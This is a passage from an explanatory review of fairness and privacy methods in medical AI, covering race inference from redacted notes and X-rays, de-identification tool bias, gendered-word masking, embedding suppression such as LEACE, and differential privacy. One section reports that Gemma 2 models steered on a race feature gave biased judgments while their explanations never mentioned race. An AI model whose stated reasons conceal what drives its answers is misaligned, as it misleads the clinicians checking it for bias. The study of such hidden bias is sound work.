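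A more reliable solution is to test everyone for the illness, as the Pune researchers did with lung function tests and Apple did with blood pressure cuffs, but this costs far more than using existing records. Obermeyer and colleagues could change the label without new tests because the hospital already had diagnoses and laboratory results for the same patients. Search logs and step counts usually come with neither.

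## Clinical notes and images with race removed

An engineer can hide race from a model that uses insurance claims by leaving out one column, but clinical notes and X-rays have no such column. Race may appear in the text of a note, and it isn't written on an X-ray at all. Neither is behavioural data, but hospitals usually record patients' race separately, so researchers can check whether software can still infer it from a note or image that doesn't include it.

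### Guessing race from nurses' notes

*Write It Like You See It* (Adam, Yang and colleagues, 2022) used 4.2 million notes, mostly written by nurses, about 57,839 patients at one hospital in Boston and one in New York. All the patients had reported their race as Black or White.

To decide what to redact, the researchers trained a simple classifier to predict race from the words in the notes, then looked through the most predictive words for any that named a race. They deleted "African-American", "African", "Black", "Creole", "Caucasian" and "White". From the New York notes they also deleted area codes, neighbourhoods and hospitals that could indicate race.

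New classifiers trained on the redacted notes could still distinguish Black patients from White patients, with an AUC of 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York. The best classifier had an AUC above 0.7 in every subgroup the researchers checked, including people with diabetes and newborns in intensive care.

Some of the remaining clues were medical, such as sickle-cell disease and asthma, which are more common in Black patients. Others were cultural. In New York, "Baptist" and "Bible" pointed to Black patients, and "Russian" and "kosher" to White ones. In Boston, the words that pointed most strongly to a White patient were "reddened" and "ecchymotic", which means bruised. Nurses should record redness and bruising in everyone, so Adam and colleagues suspect that nurses sometimes overlook them on dark skin, though the notes alone can't prove it.

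Adding words such as "Baptist" and "kosher" to the list of forbidden words probably wouldn't have hidden race. When the researchers deleted the 25 most revealing words for each race from the Boston notes, the AUC fell only to 0.73.

Adam and colleagues also asked 42 physicians to guess the patient's race from each of ten redacted notes, half of them about Black patients. The physicians were right 54% of the time and described about three-quarters of their answers as complete guesses. The researchers conclude that a doctor supervising a model that uses such notes probably couldn't tell if it was relying on race.

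However, the survey doesn't show that software is better than doctors at this task. The researchers chose four notes that a model had classified correctly, four that it had got wrong and two that it was unsure about, so the model would have scored about 50% on these ten. The physicians also judged each patient from a single note, while the best classifier had all of a patient's notes, about 24 on average in Boston.

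Human readers may be a poor check on redaction. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) has language models read police reports with race-related details removed and guess whether the arrested person is non-White. The paper notes that a language model may lack an experienced prosecutor's knowledge of the county but pick up clues that no person would notice.

### Biased treatment decisions

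A model that can infer a patient's race doesn't necessarily use it. To test whether it would, Adam and colleagues combined real notes with invented treatment decisions. They took 2,014 Black and 2,014 White adults, pretended that a random half had a condition such as acute pain, and assigned treatment less often to the Black patients who had it. In one version, 80% of White patients with the condition received treatment, compared with 70% of Black patients.

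They then trained a model to predict these decisions from the redacted notes and the presence of the condition. They had assigned the condition at random, so it was equally common in both groups, and a model that could not infer race should have recommended treatment equally often for both. But the trained model recommended treatment 3 percentage points less often for Black patients. When the gap in the training decisions was 30 points, the gap in the model's recommendations was nearly 10.

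About a third of the bias therefore remained after redaction. Adam and colleagues think the gap shrank because the model couldn't identify race perfectly. They report no comparison with unredacted notes, so it is unclear how much the deletions helped. The deletions may have changed little, because notes rarely mention race. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, found race mentioned in only 4.3% of the discharge summaries they took from the same Boston database.

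The simulation shows how bias can persist after notes are redacted, but not how often this happens in hospitals. As with the care-need algorithm, the bias was in the outcome the model learned to predict, and redaction did not change that outcome.

### Race inside a language model

Ahsan and Wallace examined how two small versions of Gemma 2, an open language model from Google, represent race when they process discharge summaries. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks a network's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable idea. One feature in each model responded strongly to "African American", but also to words about cocaine use, gunshot wounds and prison. On its own, it distinguished Black patients from White ones with an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger.

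This result is weaker evidence of hidden clues than the nursing-note study, because nobody had redacted the summaries. About 10% of the patients in the Boston database are Black. If doctors mention race mainly when a patient is Black, mentions in 4.3% of the summaries could cover up to 43% of Black patients. Those mentions alone would be enough for an AUC of about 0.71.

The researchers then strengthened the feature while the models assessed 500 patients' hospital stays. The share of patients judged at risk of becoming belligerent rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Strengthening the corresponding feature for White patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger.

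Instructed to state each patient's race before answering, the models usually wrote that the patient was Black. Yet none of their explanations gave race as a reason, so a doctor checking them for racial bias would have found no sign of it. However, the experiment forced the feature far above its normal level, so the results don't show how much race affects the models' answers about ordinary notes.

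### Race in X-rays and scans

Radiologists generally believe they can't tell a patient's race from an X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to identify race, using three collections of chest X-rays from about 209,000 patients. The AUC was between 0.97 and 0.99 for Asian, Black and White patients, and it stayed above 0.91 when the researchers trained a network on one collection and tested it on another. The networks also recognised race in chest CT scans (AUC 0.87 to 0.96) and mammograms (0.81).

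The researchers tested several possible explanations. In some of the tests in the table, they gave a model only the suspected clue, without the image. In others, they gave the model images with the clue removed or degraded.

| Possible explanation | What the model received | AUC for race |
|---|---|---|
| Body build | Body mass index only | 0.55 |
| Breast density | Density and age only | 0.61 |
| Disease | Diagnoses only | 0.52–0.61 |
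| Disease | X-rays with no abnormal finding | 0.91–0.95 |
| Several factors together | Age, sex, disease and body build only | 0.64–0.65 |
| Bone density | X-rays with the brightest areas dimmed | 0.95–0.96 |
| Image quality | X-rays reduced to 160 by 160 pixels | Above 0.95 |
| Image quality | X-rays with added noise | 0.74–0.80 |
| Image quality | Blurred X-rays | 0.64–0.72 |

Body build, breast density and recorded disease reveal far less about race than the images do. Dimming the bones in the images hardly affected how well networks recognised race, although some bone may have remained visible. Networks trained on images from a single machine or hospital still recognised race, so differences in equipment can't explain their success either.

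One result suggests that disease may matter more than the table implies. When the researchers trained a network on X-rays with the same mix of diseases in each racial group, the AUC was only 0.75. They list this figure but don't discuss it in the main text. The balanced set may have been smaller, which could also explain the low AUC.

The information about race was spread across the image. In *Reading Race*, an early version of the paper, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) divided each X-ray into nine squares. Blacking out any one of them left the AUC at 0.90 or 0.91. When a network received only one square, its AUC was 0.87 or 0.88 for squares in the top row, but 0.60 for the bottom centre square. The researchers also filtered out the large shapes until they could no longer tell that the picture was an X-ray, and the network still recognised race.

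Gichoya and colleagues conclude that removing race from medical images may be impossible. In their tests, only severe damage to the image hid it, and that damage would also hide signs of disease. But Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, found that cropping chest X-rays to a box around the lungs can make a diagnostic model rely less on race without making its diagnoses worse. The cropped image can still reveal race even if the model relies on it less, so the two results are compatible.

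Other kinds of image may reveal less. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks could predict age and sex accurately from heart ultrasound videos, but were much less accurate for race and did not work well at other hospitals. The study suggests that the networks inferred race from other characteristics that differ between racial groups.

Gichoya and colleagues also write that models appear to use their ability to recognise race in ways that lead to different health outcomes, but their experiments didn't test this. They cite earlier research in which chest X-ray software wrongly classified Black patients and women as healthy more often than White patients and men. Race recognition is one possible cause of that gap, and faulty labels are another.

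### Whose names the removal tools miss

Hospitals that share clinical notes usually run them through software that finds and deletes names. If the software misses more names in some groups, those patients get less privacy. *In the Name of Fairness* (Xiao, Pollard and colleagues, 2023) tested nine such tools on 100 discharge notes from a Boston hospital group. The original names had already been removed, so the researchers filled the gaps with names from 16 sets that differed in gender, race, popularity and the decade when the first names were popular. This produced 16,000 notes with 116,160 name mentions.

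The table shows how many names each tool found and how many of its deletions were really names. The last column gives the average difference, in percentage points, between each racial group's result and the result for all four groups together.

| Tool | Names found | Deletions that were names | Average difference by race |
|---|---|---|---|
| flair | 97.4% | 92.0% | 0.6 |
| Microsoft | 96.0% | 66.4% | 2.3 |
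| NeuroNER | 94.4% | 94.6% | 4.5 |
| Amazon | 92.5% | 92.3% | 2.2 |
| Stanza | 88.1% | 67.8% | 1.6 |
| Google | 86.9% | 60.9% | 2.5 |
| Philter | 79.4% | 22.7% | 0.0 |
| MIST | 75.1% | 47.4% | 2.2 |
| spaCy | 62.9% | 91.7% | 1.3 |

The tools from Amazon, Microsoft and Google all found White and Hispanic names more often than Black and Asian ones. Gender made less difference, and most tools did slightly better on women's names. On average, the nine tools found very rare White names more often than moderately common Asian names.

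NeuroNER's 4.5-point difference is an average, so it can understate the gap for the worst-affected group. NeuroNER did especially badly on Asian names. If only that group was below average, the tool's detection rate for Asian names would be about 9 points below its overall rate, and it would miss roughly 15% of Asian names and 3% of the others. Philter performed equally across the groups, but it missed a fifth of all names, and more than three-quarters of what it deleted was not a name.

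The names hardest to detect often had a second meaning, such as "An" or "Cleveland". This doesn't explain the racial gap, because the gap remained when Xiao and colleagues compared only such names, including "Faith", "Prince" and "Young". Most tools also did worse when a name didn't match the gender implied by the surrounding text, which could leave transgender patients less protected.

To reduce the gaps, the researchers retrained two of the tools on 1,000 clinical notes filled with names from all 16 sets, then tested them on other names from the same sets. NeuroNER's average difference by race fell from 4.4 points to 1.9, and the share of names it found rose from 95.3% to 97.8%. For spaCy, the share rose from 62.3% to 95.0%, but the difference by race fell only from 2.7 points to 2.4, so it became larger relative to the number of names spaCy missed. Retraining NeuroNER only on popular names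 lowered the share it found to 86.5%.

Newer tools have a similar weakness. Zambare, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification*, tested models that found 99% of identifying details in notes with typical American names and addresses but did substantially worse on details from other cultures, including Chinese and Indian ones. Small models retrained on more varied details outperformed much larger ones.

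Removing every name wouldn't make a note anonymous. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) warns that even after the obvious identifiers are gone, someone can use a patient's occupation, location and family relationships to recover sensitive facts.

### Removing gendered words

Gender may be easier to remove from notes than race, because much of the information about it is in a few common words. *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* (Hertwig, Herzog and Kozyreva, 2023) cites *Interpretable bias mitigation for textual data* (Minot, Cheney and colleagues, 2021) as evidence that removing gendered language reduces bias without reducing accuracy. The 2021 study measured how well software could still detect a patient's gender, but not whether the software's medical errors became more equal.

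The researchers ranked words by frequency, separately for notes about women and notes about men. If a word has rank *r* in one list and *q* in the other, its score is proportional to |*r*^(−1/3) − *q*^(−1/3)|^(3/4). The formula gives more weight to common words. For example, a word ranked 10th in one list and 1,000th in the other scores about three times as much as a word ranked 1,000th and 100,000th.

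They then deleted the words with the highest scores. The first 268, which included pronouns and words like "husband", made up 10% of the total difference between the two sets of notes. Deleting them reduced a classifier's score for detecting gender from above 0.9 to about 0.2, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Its scores for detecting most of the ten illnesses in the study hardly changed. For six of the ten, the researchers could delete words making up about 80% of the difference before performance fell noticeably.

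Choosing the words by hand was less reliable. Minot and colleagues deleted 20 obviously gendered words from a smaller dataset, and after one round of training a classifier could no longer detect gender. After ten rounds, it scored 0.88, compared with 0.94 before the deletions. Testing a classifier after too little training can therefore make masking look more successful than it is.

Masking can reduce unequal errors without harming diagnosis if the deleted words cause the bias and carry little medical information. The second condition held for most of the illnesses that Minot and colleagues studied, but not for urinary tract infections, which are more common in women. The classifier was already poor at detecting these infections, and heavy deletion left it no better than guessing. Words such as "hysterectomy" and "Flomax", a drug often prescribed for prostate problems, reveal gender but also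 describe the patient's health.

An experiment by Rickman, described in *Sex and gender in digital mental health*, meets the first condition by design. Rickman took 617 real long-term-care records and made male and female versions of each that differed only in gendered words. Google's Gemma model kept the objective language about cognitive decline and fracture risk when it summarised the male version of a case, but emphasised emotional sensitivity and anxiety when it summarised the female version. Replacing the gendered words with neutral ones would remove this difference, because the two versions would be identical. Meta's Llama 3 did not show the difference, so using another model could also have avoided the problem.

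Real notes about girls and boys differ in more than their pronouns. In *A Data-Centric Approach to Detecting and Mitigating Demographic Bias*, Ive, Bondaronek and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to detect anxiety in children, using notes written at an American children's hospital before the children's first anxiety diagnosis. The share of anxious children the model missed was, on average, 9 percentage points higher for girls than for boys. Boys' notes were about 540 words longer, and more of them came from specialist departments.

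The researchers tried two changes to the training notes. One replaced names with labels such as "person1" and gendered pronouns with "they". The other removed the 20% of sentences with the least distinctive vocabulary. For each version, the table shows the percentage of anxious girls missed minus the percentage of anxious boys missed.

| Age | Original notes | Neutral names and pronouns | Least informative sentences removed |
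|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13 | 7 | 2 |
| 8 | 4 | 12 | 0 |
| 10 | 8 | 9 | 14 |
| 12 | 8 | 14 | 9 |
| 15 | 13 | 10 | 7 |

Replacing names and pronouns with neutral ones slightly widened the average gap. The researchers changed only the training notes, so the test notes still contained the gendered words. Masking both sets might have worked better. But if the gap came mainly from what doctors wrote about girls and boys, changing "she" to "they" would probably not close it.

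Ive and colleagues report that removing sentences reduced the average gap by 27%, but results varied widely with age. Among five-year-olds, the gap nearly closed because the model missed more boys (34% instead of 24%), while the share of girls it missed fell by only one point. Among 15-year-olds, the model missed fewer anxious children of both sexes but raised more false alarms. The model was weak to begin with, classifying only about 61% of children correctly.

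## Removing group information from a model's internal representation

Attribute suppression can be applied to the data itself, for example by deleting words from a note, or to a model's embedding. An embedding has no separate column for sex or race, and the information is usually spread across many of its numbers, so an engineer has to find it before removing it.

### Probes and suppression methods

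The engineer starts by training a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts the group from the embedding alone. If the probe identifies the sex of new people much more often than guessing would, the embedding contains information about sex. The engineer then alters the embedding, or retrains the model, until a new probe does no better than guessing. Finally, the engineer measures how much worse the altered embedding is at its real task, such as detecting a disease. This procedure requires knowing the group of each person in the training data.

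*Adversarial training* uses two networks. The first produces embeddings for predicting the disease, and the second predicts the group from those embeddings. Whenever the second network is right, training adjusts the first to make the group harder to predict.

A cheaper approach leaves the model alone and changes its finished embeddings. Each embedding is a point in a space with one dimension per number, and the average point for women usually lies in some direction from the average point for men. Flattening the space along that direction makes the two averages coincide. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, describe a common method of this kind called LEACE, which changes the embeddings as little as possible overall. If *E′* is the altered embedding, LEACE ensures that

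mean(*E′* | women) = mean(*E′* | men).

After the removal method is applied, a linear probe, which only adds up weighted numbers, can't predict a person's group better than a constant guess on the data used to fit the method.

Other probes may still succeed where a linear probe fails. Suppose one number in the embedding is 0 for every man, −1 for half of the women and +1 for the other half. The average is 0 for both sexes, so a linear probe fails. But a rule that checks whether the number is 0 identifies everyone's sex.

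### An audit of behavioural biometrics

*Identity by Design, Demographics by Accident* (Khan, Nilackshan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on nine datasets of eye movements, voices, typing and walking. The models' task was authentication, checking that a user is who they claim to be, so the audit did not measure diagnostic errors. The researchers trained several kinds of probe on each model's embeddings and reported the most accurate one.

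The best results for identifying sex were 94.8% from voice, 77.8% from gaze, 70.4% from gait and 69.1% from typing. The typing result is weaker than it looks because that dataset had 60 men and 39 women, so always answering "male" would be right about 61% of the time, and the published percentages suggest a test set of only 42 samples. Sex could not be identified from the embeddings of two gait models on a dataset of 53 people, but on a larger dataset it could be identified 62 to 64% of the time.

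Khan and colleagues then applied four suppression methods to the finished embeddings. The table shows some of the results. Authentication error is measured at the setting where the system rejects the right person as often as it accepts a wrong one, so an error of 50% is no better than guessing.

| Model | Suppression method | Sex identified correctly | Authentication error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice (ECAPA-TDNN) | Adversarial | 86.1% → 52.1% | 0.90% → 0.97% |
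| Voice (WavLM) | Adversarial | 94.8% → 57.0% | 4.6% → 4.8% |
| Typing with motion sensors | Adversarial | 63.5% → 53.4% | 12.2% → 13.0% |
| Typing with motion sensors | Removing directions | 63.5% → 55.4% | 12.2% → 44.7% |
| Gait | Removing directions | 67.1% → 72.4% | 4.7% → 5.4% |

The voice models revealed the most about sex, but suppression also worked best on them. Khan and colleagues think this is because voice embeddings store sex in directions separate from those that identify the speaker. In typing, they argue, the same timing and pressure signals carry both sex and identity, so removing one damages the other. This can't be the whole explanation, because the choice of method mattered at least as much as the type of data. In one typing model, the adversarial method hid sex with little loss in authentication performance, while removing directions made the same model almost useless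 for authentication.

Suppression sometimes made sex easier to detect. The largest increase was in a gaze model, from 57% to 79%. A suppression method can't add information about the sex of someone outside its training data, so the probes used before suppression had probably missed information that was already there. Chance may also explain part of the increase, since the dataset had only 96 people.

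*FeatureSense* (Chhaglani, Gomasta and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a health application. It selects sound measurements that reveal less about a speaker's age, sex and ethnicity but still allow software to detect coughs. However, the method is designed to protect privacy, and detecting a cough is much easier than diagnosing its cause.

### Encoding a group and using it

An embedding can *encode* a group, meaning a probe can find it there, without the disease model *using* that information. For example, a chest X-ray often shows the patient's sex, but this need not affect a model's estimate of whether the patient has pneumonia. Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues therefore argue in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* (2023) that finding a group in an embedding doesn't show that the model is unfair.

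The most thorough tests of whether hiding patients' group from a model equalises its medical prediction errors across groups use chest X-rays, because hospitals have released hundreds of thousands of them with findings and patient details. The adversarial experiment on detecting depression from speech also measured such errors, but it covered only 107 people.

In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured separately whether a model's embeddings encode patient characteristics and whether a classifier uses them. They studied 230,697 X-rays of 60,518 patients at a Boston hospital. They removed the linear trace of one characteristic at a time from the embeddings, then retrained a classifier to detect ten findings, such as pneumonia or fluid in the lungs. If the classifier got worse, it had been using that characteristic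 or something closely related to it.

| Attribute | AUC of a probe for the attribute | Loss in AUC for the findings after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | Less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

Sex was the easiest of these attributes to detect, but removing it caused almost no loss in performance. The strength of the association between an attribute and a finding explained about half of the variation in performance loss, while the ease with which a probe could detect the attribute explained very little.

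Removing information about race didn't make the classifier perform more equally across racial groups either. The difference in AUC between the best-served and worst-served groups was 0.071 before removal and 0.070 after. Removing information about heart failure and an irregular heart rhythm widened the difference to 0.079, because these conditions had helped predict the findings.

This is weaker evidence against suppression than it seems. The removal method shifts the embeddings of everyone in a racial group by the same amount, which hardly changes the AUC within the group, as in the step-count example. If the original classifier gave all Black patients scores that were too low, removal could have corrected this without visibly changing that AUC. Removal was also incomplete, since a nonlinear probe could still predict race from the embeddings with an AUC of 0.91.

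### Moving a corrected model to another hospital

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, compared how often models missed disease in each group. They trained 3,456 models on X-rays from the same Boston hospital to detect an enlarged heart, a collapsed lung, fluid around the lungs or the absence of any finding. Of the six training methods they used, two were adversarial and two gave more weight to groups that were under-represented or on which the model did badly.

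Ordinary models missed disease at rates that differed by up to 30 percentage points between age groups. The gaps tended to be larger in models whose embeddings contained more information about the group. The correlation was 0.82 for age in models for predicting the absence of any finding, and 0.59 for sex in models for detecting a collapsed lung. This suggests that the models were using group information but doesn't prove it, since a training setting could affect both the embedding and the gap.

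At the Boston hospital, ordinary models missed an enlarged heart at rates that differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 or over. Adversarial training and one of the weighting methods could close this gap without much loss in AUC. However, fairer models tended to have larger *calibration gaps*, meaning that their risk estimates were closer to the actual rates of illness for some groups than for others. In a well-calibrated model, 20 out of 100 patients with an estimated risk of 20% are ill.

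The researchers then tested the models on five other collections of X-rays from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Models that were more accurate in Boston were generally more accurate elsewhere too, but fairness carried over less reliably. In five of the 16 combinations of finding and patient grouping, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In three more, fairness in Boston was only weakly related to fairness elsewhere.

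A gap between groups can appear at a new hospital because the change of hospital affects one group more than another. For example, an ordinary model trained on X-rays from Stanford in California wrongly classified ill women and ill men as healthy about equally often. On the Boston X-rays, this error rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men.

The comparison between methods gives some support to suppressing group information. Averaged over 42 combinations of new dataset, finding and patient grouping, adversarially trained models came closest to the fairest model available. Choosing the model whose embedding revealed least about the group also worked better than choosing the one with the smallest gap in Boston. Yang and colleagues report extremely small p-values for these comparisons, but those values seem to come from resampling the same 42 results 1,000 times, which would make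 the findings look more certain than they are. Lab Manager's *AI Medical Image Analyses Can Be Biased*, a republished university news release, describes the advantage of adversarial training over the weighting methods as slight.

### Erasing age, sex and race together

Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure*, used LEACE to erase age, sex and race from two existing image models' embeddings of X-rays from 15,000 Stanford patients. They then trained small classifiers on the erased embeddings from each model, BiomedCLIP and RAD-DINO. The last three rows of the table compare how often these classifiers called ill patients healthy in the two age groups versus the largest age group, and in Black patients versus White patients.

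| | BiomedCLIP | RAD-DINO |
|---|---|---|
| AUC of a nonlinear probe for age | 0.82 → 0.56 | 0.85 → 0.69 |
| AUC of a nonlinear probe for sex | 0.91 → 0.79 | 0.998 → 0.994 |
| Gap for patients under 40 | 16.7 → 5.4 points | 13.6 → 10.1 points |
| Gap for patients aged 40 to 60 | 8.6 → 3.5 points | 6.9 → 5.1 points |
| Gap for Black patients | 9.5 → 4.4 points | 10.6 → 9.6 points |

Erasure narrowed the age gaps, especially in BiomedCLIP, where it also removed more of the information about age. It probably helped because young people's X-rays more often show nothing wrong, so a classifier that can detect youth is more likely to call young patients healthy. Overall AUC fell by only 0.01 to 0.02.

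The benefit did not extend to every group. The BiomedCLIP classifier misclassified ill patients aged 80 or over as healthy 2.7 points less often than the comparison group before erasure, and 3.5 points more often afterwards. The change for Black patients was too uncertain to count as an improvement. All of these results come from three training runs on one hospital's data, so the exact sizes of the changes are uncertain.

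Applying LEACE to RAD-DINO's internal representation lowered the AUC of a linear probe for sex from 0.998 to 0.683, but a nonlinear probe still identified sex almost perfectly. An engineer who tested with only a linear probe would have greatly overestimated how much information about sex LEACE had removed.

Askari and Golnari also tested whether erasure protected privacy, by simulating an attacker who tries to work out whether a particular patient's X-rays were in the training data. Erasure barely changed the attacker's AUC, which went from 0.698 to 0.700 for one BiomedCLIP classifier and from 0.907 to 0.913 for one based on RAD-DINO. Shorter training and simpler classifiers reduced this risk much more than erasing group information did.

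### How suppression removes medical signal

He and colleagues show how hiding an attribute can go wrong when it is closely tied to the illness. They used 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand, to detect collapsed lungs while hiding the presence of a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat the condition. The same calculation applies when the hidden attribute is demographic, such as belonging to an age group in which a disease is more common.

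About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. Suppose a perfect classifier gives a score of 1 to every collapsed lung and 0 to every other image. Its average score is then 0.88 for images with a tube and 0.11 for those without. LEACE forces these averages to be equal. If this happens by lowering every score in the tube group by the same amount, the reduction is 0.77, and the scores become:

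| | Collapsed lung | No collapsed lung |
|---|---|---|
| Tube | 0.23 | −0.77 |
| No tube | 1 | 0 |

An image of a treated collapsed lung now scores only slightly above an image with neither a tube nor a collapsed lung. The small errors that any real classifier makes would put many such pairs in the wrong order.

The real data showed the same pattern. With RAD-DINO embeddings, LEACE reduced a linear classifier's AUC for collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731, and treated cases became harder to detect than untreated ones. A nonlinear classifier's AUC fell only from 0.918 to 0.897, because the embeddings still contained the information in a form it could use.

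LEACE didn't fully hide the tube either. Among patients with the same diagnosis, a probe could still detect it with an AUC of 0.771, down from 0.870. He and colleagues prove that linear methods can't avoid this conflict when the attribute and the illness are related. Equalising the groups' averages over all patients must then either destroy the linear signal for the illness or leave some trace of the attribute among patients with the same diagnosis.

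They therefore changed LEACE to remove only the differences between images that share a diagnosis. The linear classifier's AUC recovered to 0.865, and the tube was no easier to detect within a diagnosis than after ordinary LEACE (0.767).

Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, explain why complete suppression has a cost whatever the method. If the embedding contains no trace of the group, a screen with a single threshold flags the same share *q* of groups A and B. When a share *p*<sub>A</sub> of group A is ill, the screen must be wrong about at least |*q* − *p*<sub>A</sub>| of that group, and the same applies to B. The two error rates therefore satisfy

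*e*<sub>A</sub> + *e*<sub>B</sub> ≥ |*p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>B</sub>|.

Suppose 30% of old people and 5% of young people have a disease. A screen that flags 5% of each group misses at least 25 ill people per 100 old people. A screen that flags 30% of each group raises at least 25 false alarms per 100 young people. The minimum number of errors is much smaller for rare illnesses, because the groups' disease rates can differ by only a percentage point or so.

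Suppressing group information can also do harm when an illness is equally common in both groups but presents differently in each. If patients in one group tend to have more severe disease, suppression can give a severe case in that group the same embedding as a mild case in the other. Petersen and colleagues point out that this can happen even if the method compares only patients with the same diagnosis.

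Parikh and colleagues tested both kinds of suppression on five non-medical datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. To make the groups differ more, they removed half of the positive examples from the group that had fewer of them. The table shows results for one non-medical dataset and one chest X-ray dataset. A value of 0 means no gap between groups.

| | No suppression | Group hidden overall | Group hidden within each outcome |
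|---|---|---|---|
| **Dutch census data** | | | |
| AUC for the task | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Gap in error rates | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Gap in positive predictive value | 0.27 | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| **X-rays, fluid in the lungs** | | | |
| AUC for the task | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Gap in error rates | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Gap in positive predictive value | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.13 |

Hiding the group overall widened the gap in error rates in four of the five non-medical datasets but narrowed it in both X-ray tasks. After suppression, the X-ray embeddings still predicted the group with an AUC of 0.62 to 0.64, down from 0.98. Parikh and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found benefits because their methods did not fully remove the group information. Partial suppression could make a model rely less on the group while keeping most of the medical signal. This would also fit the smaller age gaps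 in the Stanford data.

Hiding the group only among people with the same outcome narrowed the gap in error rates further and reduced accuracy only slightly. This method should also transfer better to another hospital, provided the illness has the same signs there. When Parikh and colleagues changed how common the outcome was in each group, the gap in error rates stayed small (0.05 before and 0.03 after). With embeddings that hid the group regardless of outcome, the gap between the shares of each group flagged grew from 0.02 to 0.19. Neither method kept predictive values equal, so an alert would still indicate a different probability of illness in different groups.

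The within-diagnosis version needs the group and correct diagnosis of every person in the training data, and behavioural screens often lack both. If doctors have missed a disease more often in women, the method would tend to make the embeddings of undiagnosed women resemble those of healthy men, removing the signs of illness that the screen is supposed to find.

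## Formal anonymisation, missing group labels and the law

Unlike deleting names, formal anonymisation protects people's identities with a numerical guarantee. The two main kinds are *k-anonymity*, for released tables of data, and *differential privacy*, for published statistics and trained models. Unusual people are the easiest to recognise, so both methods tend to blur or leave out their data most.

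### Hiding a record among others

In a k-anonymous dataset, at least *k* people share every combination of details that an outsider might know, such as age and district. The table shows five invented patients and two ways to reach *k* = 2.

| Original record | Diagnosis | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34, North | Asthma | 30–39, North | 30–39, North |
| 36, North | Depression | 30–39, North | 30–39, North |
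| 52, South | Diabetes | 50–59, South | 50 or over, any district |
| 58, South | Asthma | 50–59, South | 50 or over, any district |
| 91, North | Parkinson's | Deleted | 50 or over, any district |

The first version omits the only patient with Parkinson's disease. The second keeps that patient, but researchers can no longer tell a 91-year-old from a 52-year-old, so they can't measure how well a screen works for very old people. Both versions keep almost all the information about patients in their thirties. Budd and colleagues used this method with *k* = 3 for the public COVID-19 recordings.

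K-anonymity works badly for long behavioural records, because almost every one is unique. In *Unique in the Crowd*, de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues (2013) studied the phone locations of 1.5 million people and found that four points, each a place and an hour, were enough to single out 95% of them. Activity data can be nearly as distinctive. In 2018, Na, Yang and colleagues matched about 95% of the adults in an American health survey to their activity records, using some demographic details as well. To make a week of step counts k-anonymous, a researcher would have to average several people's weeks, which could erase the unusual nights or slow mornings that screening relies on.

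### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect a result. Shen, Francisco and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Relationship Between Privacy and Utility in Mobile Health*, give the standard definition. Let *M* be a procedure that includes some randomness, such as training a model, and let *D*<sub>1</sub> and *D*<sub>2</sub> be two datasets that differ by one record. *M* is differentially private if, for every set *A* of possible results,

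Pr[*M*(*D*<sub>1</sub>) ∈ *A*] ≤ *e*<sup>ε</sup> Pr[*M*(*D*<sub>2</sub>) ∈ *A*] + δ.

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. Ignoring δ, one person's record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most 2.7 at ε = 1. At ε = 8 the limit is nearly 3,000, although real attacks usually achieve far less.

The definition also limits what a model can learn from a small group. If δ is zero, removing *m* people changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most *e*<sup>*m*ε</sup>. With ε = 0.1 and five patients, that factor is 1.65, so a model can learn very little that is found only in those five records. Medical studies use looser settings, which allow a few records to affect the model much more. The harm to small groups then comes mainly from the training method.

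*Differential privacy for medical deep learning*, a review, describes the usual training method. For each record, the software calculates the change in the model that would reduce the error on that record. It *clips* these changes, shrinking any that exceed a fixed limit. It then averages them, adds random noise and updates the model.

Suppose a batch contains 90 patients from a large group and 10 from a small one. The model fits the large group fairly well, so each of its records contributes a change of only −0.5. It fits the small group badly, so each of those records contributes +6. The total is −45 + 60 = +15, and ordinary training moves the model towards the small group. If each record's contribution is limited to a size of 1, the small group contributes only 10 instead of 60. The total becomes −35, and the model moves towards the large group instead. The amount of noise doesn't depend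 on the group, so it also obscures a small group's contribution more easily.

### Intensive-care records and X-rays

Suriyakumar, Papernot and colleagues (2020), in *Chasing Your Long Tails*, tested this method on 21,877 intensive-care stays and 112,120 chest X-rays. The table compares ordinary training with their strongest privacy setting, where ε was between about 0.8 and 3.5. The intensive-care figures are for a simple linear model.

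| Prediction | AUC, ordinary training | AUC, strong privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Death in intensive care | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Stay longer than three days | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Need for a drug to raise blood pressure | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| 14 X-ray findings, average | 0.84 | 0.49 |

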